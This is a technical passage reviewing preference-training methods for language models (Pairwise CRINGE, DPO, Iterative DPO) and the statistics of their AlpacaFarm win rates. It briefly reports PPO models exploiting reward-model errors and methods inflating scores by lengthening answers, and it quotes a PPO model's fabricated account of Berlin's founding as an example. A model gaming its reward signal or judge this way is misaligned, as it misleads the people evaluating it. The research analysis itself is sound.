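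The weakness comes from putting the cross-entropy term inside the gate. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability falls from −60 to −70 and the rejected one's from −60 to −100. The cross-entropy loss rises from 60 to 70, but the gate shrinks from 0.27 to 0.02, so the total loss falls from about 16 to 1.3. Training can therefore reduce the loss by more than 90% while the preferred response becomes 22,000 times less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, describe the same flaw in DPO, whose loss can approach its minimum just by making the rejected response less likely.

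The usual remedy keeps the cross-entropy term outside the gate, with a constant weight, so it continues to act after the DPO part has faded. When Cho and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters this way, the term dominated and pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards 100% and the model far from its starting point. Their analysis of the loss showed that too small a weight leads to the same problem as plain DPO. Mao and colleagues add that methods with such a term prevent collapse on maths data but tend to do poorly on chat benchmarks. Pairwise CRINGE's cross-entropy term fades along with the rest of the loss, which should limit this kind of overfitting but give weaker protection against collapse.

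Mouiche and Bahi's own remedy also uses a gate, but theirs multiplies only the rejected response's part of the DPO loss and closes when that response is already very unlikely, whatever the margin. They also exclude the gate from the gradient, so the model can't lower the loss by closing it. With this change, the preferred responses' log-probability rose by about 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9. The margin grew by about 8.5 instead of 14.5, so a better model can have a smaller margin.

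It is not known whether Pairwise CRINGE causes displacement in practice. Xu and colleagues did not report how the probability of preferred responses changed, and no later paper seems to have measured it. The higher F1 in the repetition test suggests that any displacement there was not severe, but F1 measures word overlap, so this is only indirect evidence. Their instruction-following test used data from AlpacaFarm, where Razin and colleagues found pairs that cause displacement under DPO. Tracking the probability of preferred responses would take little extra compute, because the training program already computes their log-probability at every step to get the margin.

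## Instruction following: comparison with PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues also tested Pairwise CRINGE on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following general instructions, using human preferences for training. Most instructions have many acceptable answers, so responses are harder to score automatically than repeated phrases are to count. Their claim that the method outperforms PPO and DPO comes from this test. Pairwise CRINGE got the highest score, but its lead over DPO is small when both methods have the same number of training rounds.

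### The AlpacaFarm benchmark

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* as a cheap way to compare methods that learn from preferences. They fine-tuned Llama 7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The resulting model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and crowd workers chose the better answer in each pair, at a cost of about $3,000. The benchmark also has 20,000 unlabelled instructions for methods such as PPO.

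The test uses 805 prompts from five public collections. The prompts include a request to suggest toys that encourage imaginative play and a question about what would have happened if Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. For each prompt, a language model judge compares the trained model's answer with one from Davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer.

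AlpacaFarm's standard judge is a pool of 13 simulated annotators, each a different prompt for GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci-003 itself. Its verdicts match the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person's do (66%). Errors on single prompts matter less when ranking whole methods. Dubois and colleagues ranked methods and existing models separately with simulated annotators and with people, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

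### A second round with a reward model

The first round of training uses the human preference pairs. For the second, Xu and colleagues made new pairs automatically:

1. The model from the first round writes four responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores all four.
3. The response with the highest score becomes the preferred one in a new pair, and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected one.
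4. Training runs again with the new pairs.

Using the best and worst of four responses makes the labels more reliable, because the reward model is less likely to get the order wrong when the gap in scores is wide. If the scores follow a bell curve, that gap averages about 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for two responses picked at random.

Xu and colleagues also ran these steps with DPO and called the result Iterative DPO.

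### Win rates

All the methods below started from the fine-tuned Llama model. The numbers are win rates against Davinci-003, in per cent.

| Method | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 36.7 | – |
| PPO | 48.5 | – |
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Pairwise CRINGE, hard margin | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| DPO | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0 | 54.7 |

PPO doesn't divide into rounds in the same way, because it generates and scores new responses throughout training.

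A second round improved each method, by 2.5 points on average. That is more than the gap between DPO and Pairwise CRINGE in either column, and two rounds of DPO scored higher than one round of Pairwise CRINGE. On this data, adding a round therefore helped more than switching losses would have.

For comparison, Dubois and colleagues measured win rates of 61.4% for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and 79.0% for GPT-4 when both were prompted for short answers. Even the best model in the table was well behind the leading systems of its year, as expected for a model with 7 billion parameters.

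#### Simulated preferences

AlpacaFarm also lets researchers train on simulated preferences. The same pool of annotators supplies them, but with 25% of the labels flipped at random to imitate the inconsistency of human judgements. Dubois and colleagues used these labels to train several methods that had also started from the 36.7% baseline:

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 |
| DPO | 46.8 |
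| Best of 1,024 responses, chosen by a reward model | 45.0 |
| Cross-entropy on the preferred responses | 36.6 |
| Good/bad markers | 32.4 |

PPO and DPO tied. Like Binary CRINGE, the last method converts each pair into good/bad labels, but it puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each response, trains on both with ordinary cross-entropy, and then prompts the model for "good" responses. The resulting model did worse than the baseline.

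Dubois and colleagues then had people judge the PPO model trained on simulated preferences. The automatic judge had measured a 10-point improvement over the baseline, but the human win rate was 43%, against 44% for the baseline. PPO trained on human preferences had a human win rate of 55%. The CRINGE comparison also used human preferences, so its gains over the baseline are probably real, though an automatic judge can evidently measure a large gain where people find none.

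### Does Pairwise CRINGE beat PPO and DPO?

The claim that Pairwise CRINGE outperforms DPO and PPO rests on win rates of 54.7% for Pairwise CRINGE, 50.2% for DPO and 48.5% for PPO. In this comparison, Pairwise CRINGE has two training rounds and a reward model, while DPO has one round and no reward model. Pairwise CRINGE leads DPO by 1.8 points (about 14 of the 805 prompts) when both have one round, and by 1.1 points (about nine prompts) when both have two.

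The comparison with PPO is fairer, because PPO also uses a reward model to score the model's own responses. The iterative version leads PPO by 6.2 points, and even the one-round version, which had no reward model, leads by 3.5.

#### Sampling error

A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}.$$

The difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The last column below shows each lead divided by that standard error. Researchers usually want a value of about 2 before ruling out chance.

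| Comparison | Lead (points) | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, two rounds, over PPO | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Pairwise, one round, over PPO | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Pairwise, two rounds, over DPO, one round | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Pairwise over DPO, one round each | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Pairwise over DPO, two rounds each | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise over Binary, one round each | 6.1 | 2.4 |

These figures are a little too pessimistic, because all the models answered the same prompts and faced the same opponent. A prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for another, so some of the error cancels when the models are compared. Xu and colleagues also averaged their results over three seeds (repeated runs with different random choices) but don't report how much the runs differed.

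The judge's inconsistency limits how much the error can shrink, though. Dubois and colleagues found that one verdict from the pool differs from the majority of three others about 26% of the time. That would happen if each verdict had a 20% chance of differing from the judge's usual one. At that rate, the difference between the win rates of two models with identical answers would have a standard error of about 2 points, or 1.2 points after averaging three evaluations. If Xu and colleagues used this pool, as their baseline score of 36.7% suggests, a lead of 1.1 points could come from the judge's inconsistency alone.

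The judge can also put two similar methods in the wrong order. Dubois and colleagues compared their baseline with a version of Llama fine-tuned on 52,000 examples instead of 10,000. People gave the baseline a higher win rate, 44.3% to 40.7%, but the simulated judge favoured the other model, 39.2% to 36.7%. A correlation of 0.98 over a wide range of models is compatible with mistakes of this size between models that score close together, as DPO and Pairwise CRINGE do.

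Separating the methods would take a larger test. Assuming the win rates are independent, a lead of 1.8 points would need about 6,000 prompts to reach two standard errors, and a lead of 1.1 points about 16,500.

#### Tuning

Xu and colleagues did not train the PPO model themselves, so its three seeds must be repeated evaluations of one model and don't measure how much PPO's results vary between training runs. This matters because PPO is sensitive to its settings. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, PPO's win rate usually peaked after 40 to 80 training steps, then fell as the model began to exploit errors in the reward model. Dubois and colleagues also used a drift penalty ten times larger with human preferences than with simulated ones, and tuned PPO partly to finish within a tight computing budget. A more careful PPO run might well have closed some of the gap.

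Pairwise CRINGE also has more settings to adjust than DPO, which gives it more chances of a lucky result. If someone tries four equally good settings and reports the best result, the reported win rate will on average be about one standard error too high. Tuning on a separate set of prompts avoids this problem, and AlpacaFarm reserves 2,000 prompts for this.

The test supports a more modest claim than the paper's. Pairwise CRINGE is clearly better than Binary CRINGE on preference pairs, probably better than the PPO model in the comparison, and about as good as DPO.

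### The judge's preference for long answers

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators prefer the longer of two answers 64% of the time, close to the 62% rate for people. Both also favor answers with lists. Longer answers are often more helpful, but this preference means a method can raise its win rate just by making the model's answers longer.

The methods in AlpacaFarm led to longer answers. The fine-tuned baseline averaged 278 characters, and the average rose to 683 after 40 steps of PPO on human preferences. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the baseline replied in one sentence that the German people did. A PPO model trained on simulated preferences wrote a long paragraph in which the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear that any of their methods improved knowledge or faithfulness to the facts.

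The second round of Xu and colleagues' recipe probably adds to the effect. When Dubois and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences to choose the best of four baseline responses, the chosen responses averaged 479 characters, 72% longer than the baseline's usual responses. A preferred response chosen this way will often be the longest of the four, and both DPO and Pairwise CRINGE then train the model to write more like it.

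Pairwise CRINGE may be more exposed to this than DPO in the first round because, as described earlier, a gate that uses summed log-probabilities gives most weight to pairs whose preferred response is longer. DPO's reference model cancels that effect at the start of training. If Pairwise CRINGE produced longer answers than DPO, length alone might explain a lead of one or two points. Xu and colleagues don't report the lengths, so readers can't check this from the paper.

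#### Iterative DPO and length

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later measured the problem for Iterative DPO in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds, with a separate reward model choosing the better of two responses. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a related benchmark with 805 prompts and a version of GPT-4 as the opponent. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the score would be without the advantage of longer answers.

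After three rounds, answers averaged about 5,600 characters, compared with 1,376 for the original model and about 2,000 for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues say the long answers contain meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning.

Their remedy adds a term for length to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\lambda$ is 0.02. At the start of a round the two margins are equal, so only the length term affects the weight of a pair. If the preferred response is 30 tokens longer, the DPO gate is at 0.35, and if it is 30 tokens shorter, the gate is at 0.65. This is the reverse of Pairwise CRINGE's weighting.

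| Method | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 |
| DPO | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 |
| Iterative DPO with the length term | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 |

Plain Iterative DPO scores 7 points higher than the version with the length term on raw win rate, but 5 points lower on length-controlled win rate. AlpacaFarm's win rates are raw, and a similar reversal would be enough to change the order of DPO and Pairwise CRINGE. However, most of the improvement from iteration remained after controlling for length, which suggests that Xu and colleagues' second round did more than lengthen answers.

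On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, extra rounds of training did not help, and one round of DPO had the best score. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths, rose from 72.0% to 73.7% after the first round but fell to 65.8% after the third, even with the length term. Liu and colleagues' results are a reason to test more than one ability before adding rounds.

### Settings

Xu and colleagues kept $k$ at 5, as in the original CRINGE experiments. They set $\alpha$ to 0.005 or 0.01, between 50 and 1,000 times smaller than the values of 0.5 to 5 that Adolphs and colleagues had tried for toxic replies and contradictions. The smaller values make sense because a rejected response in AlpacaFarm is usually a reasonable answer that someone liked a little less than another, and a strong penalty on each of its tokens would make the model less likely to produce a lot of good text.

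The temperature $\tau$ ranged from 1 to 10. A low temperature concentrates training on the few pairs with margins close to $b$, while a high one spreads it over most of the data. In the 60-token example from the previous section, with a cross-entropy loss of 60 and $\tau$ at 1, the push that separates the two responses has a weight of 15 when the margin equals $b$ but only 0.003 when the margin is 10 away from $b$. With $\tau$ at 10, the corresponding weights are 1.5 and 1.2.

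The choice of $b$ mattered less, and moving it from 0 to −10 changed the win rate only slightly. If $\tau$ was 10, this isn't surprising, because for a pair with a margin of 0 the change lowers the weight of the separating push only from 1.5 to 1.2. It lowers the gate itself from 0.50 to 0.27, but AdamW compensates for much of any overall change in scale.

#### Which part of the loss helped?

The hard-margin version scored 1.9 points higher than Binary CRINGE in the first round, and replacing the hard margin with the soft gate added another 4.2. The hard version has no gradient through the gate, so the larger gain from the soft gate is consistent with the earlier calculation that this gradient accounts for much of the method's effect. This gradient is also the part of Pairwise CRINGE that most resembles DPO, which may explain why the two methods scored so similarly.

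Binary CRINGE's win rate of 45.9% is harder to explain. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or below, the penalty on rejected responses looks negligible, so the method should behave almost like cross-entropy training on the preferred ones. Dubois and colleagues tried such training and found no benefit. With simulated preferences, the win rate was 36.6%, compared with 36.7% for the baseline. With human preferences and human judges, it fell from 44.3% to 37.9%.

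The small penalty may have more effect than its weight suggests. The model generated the preferred responses itself, so it already assigns them fairly high probability, and training on them with cross-entropy changes it little on average. The effect of a weak but consistent penalty on rejected responses could then add up over thousands of steps. But the two teams also used different training settings, which may account for much of the difference. A run with $\alpha$ set to zero and everything else unchanged would show how much the penalty contributes.

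### Iterative DPO in later work

Iterative DPO had more influence than the loss the paper was named after. Xu and colleagues were among the groups that trained DPO on newly generated pairs at about the same time, and later papers usually credit several of them. Liu and colleagues, for instance, cite five papers for the idea.

In the next variant from Meta, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the language model scored responses itself, replacing the reward model. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) then adapted the procedure to problems with a correct answer in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Their team included Sukhbaatar and Weston, two of the four people who developed Pairwise CRINGE.

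On GSM8K, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, so the method needed no reward model. Each preference pair contained one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The model trained in each round was the starting point and reference model for the next round.

Pang and colleagues added a cross-entropy term on the preferred solution, divided by its length:

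$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{DPO} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1. The results on the test problems were as follows.

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| DPO, one round | 61.8 |
| Cross-entropy on the model's correct solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO with cross-entropy, one round | 73.1 |
| The same, one round with twice as many pairs | 74.8 |
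| The same, two rounds | 78.0 |
| The same, four rounds | 81.6 |

This experiment includes two comparisons that would have been useful in the CRINGE papers. In the first, a model trained only on correct solutions scored 7.9 points lower than one that also learned from wrong solutions. The second tests whether another round of training helps only because it adds data. Doubling the number of pairs in one round added 1.7 points, while a second round added 4.9, so most of the benefit came from generating new solutions with the improved model. The gains then shrank to 3.1 points in the third round and 0.5 in the fourth, as one might expect with a fixed set of problems.

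#### Cross-entropy inside or outside the gate

Unlike Pairwise CRINGE, this method keeps the cross-entropy term outside the gate. In the notation of the previous section, with $g$ now standing for DPO's gate, the preferred response loses probability only if $u \cdot v / u \cdot u$ exceeds

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta\, g\, |y_w|}.$$

For a 60-token response, this threshold is 1.33 at the start of training, when the gate is 0.5, and 2.67 once the gate has fallen to 0.1. The protection against displacement grows as the margin widens, whereas in Pairwise CRINGE it weakens.

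Pang and colleagues' measurements fit this. On GSM8K, the log-probability of correct solutions fell during training with plain DPO and rose with the added term. Training on correct solutions alone also raised the probability of wrong ones, presumably because they shared much of the same wording.

The cross-entropy term mattered more on some benchmarks than on others. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one round with it raised accuracy from 12.5% to 17.7%, while plain DPO gave 12.4%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 84.8% with the term and to 82.8% with plain DPO. Pang and colleagues also caution that it is unclear how the method would do on general instructions without a single best answer, which is what AlpacaFarm tests. Still, their results raise the possibility that Pairwise CRINGE's small lead over DPO comes from its cross-entropy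 term. Adding the same term to DPO on AlpacaFarm would test this directly.

#### A baseline for reinforcement learning

By 2025, researchers were using Iterative DPO as a baseline for newer methods. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with known answers and averaged its accuracy over three sets of maths problems.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
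|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 |
| RAFT (correct solutions only) | 52.3 |
| PPO | 52.5 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 56.3 |

RAFT generates solutions, discards the wrong ones, trains on the rest with cross-entropy and repeats. It beat Iterative DPO even though it uses no negative examples. RAFT++ adds PPO's limit on updates and a correction for solutions that a slightly older version of the model generated, and it nearly matched GRPO.

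Xiong and colleagues compared whole training systems, and the Iterative DPO run used different software from the others. Their result is therefore better evidence about which system to choose than about the value of negative examples, and it does not necessarily contradict Pang and colleagues' finding that wrong solutions helped. Pang and colleagues kept the problems and the source of the solutions the same in their comparison, and used a DPO loss with a cross-entropy term.

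They did find that negative examples clearly hurt in one case. In reinforcement learning, training on problems where every attempted solution was wrong could make the model much worse, and most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler algorithm came from ignoring such problems. Methods that train on pairs of right and wrong solutions avoid this, since a problem with no correct solution produces no pair. Binary CRINGE could run into this problem, because it can train on a bad response even when there is no good one.

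Negative examples also helped later in training. RAFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but its solutions quickly became less varied, which left it less to learn from, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that labelling a whole solution wrong because of its final answer may be too coarse, a weakness that CRINGE shares.

Iterative DPO is still in use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), devotes a section to it. *LegalDrill* (2026), which trains small models for legal reasoning, describes several rounds of it as a way to improve reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches the version with a cross-entropy term, which users of the popular training library TRL can select with a single setting.

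Pairwise CRINGE has had no comparable uptake, and no independent test of it seems to have been published. Liu and colleagues cite the Pairwise CRINGE paper only for Iterative DPO. Pang and colleagues mention Pairwise CRINGE as another iterative method, but they built on DPO and did not include Pairwise CRINGE in their comparisons.
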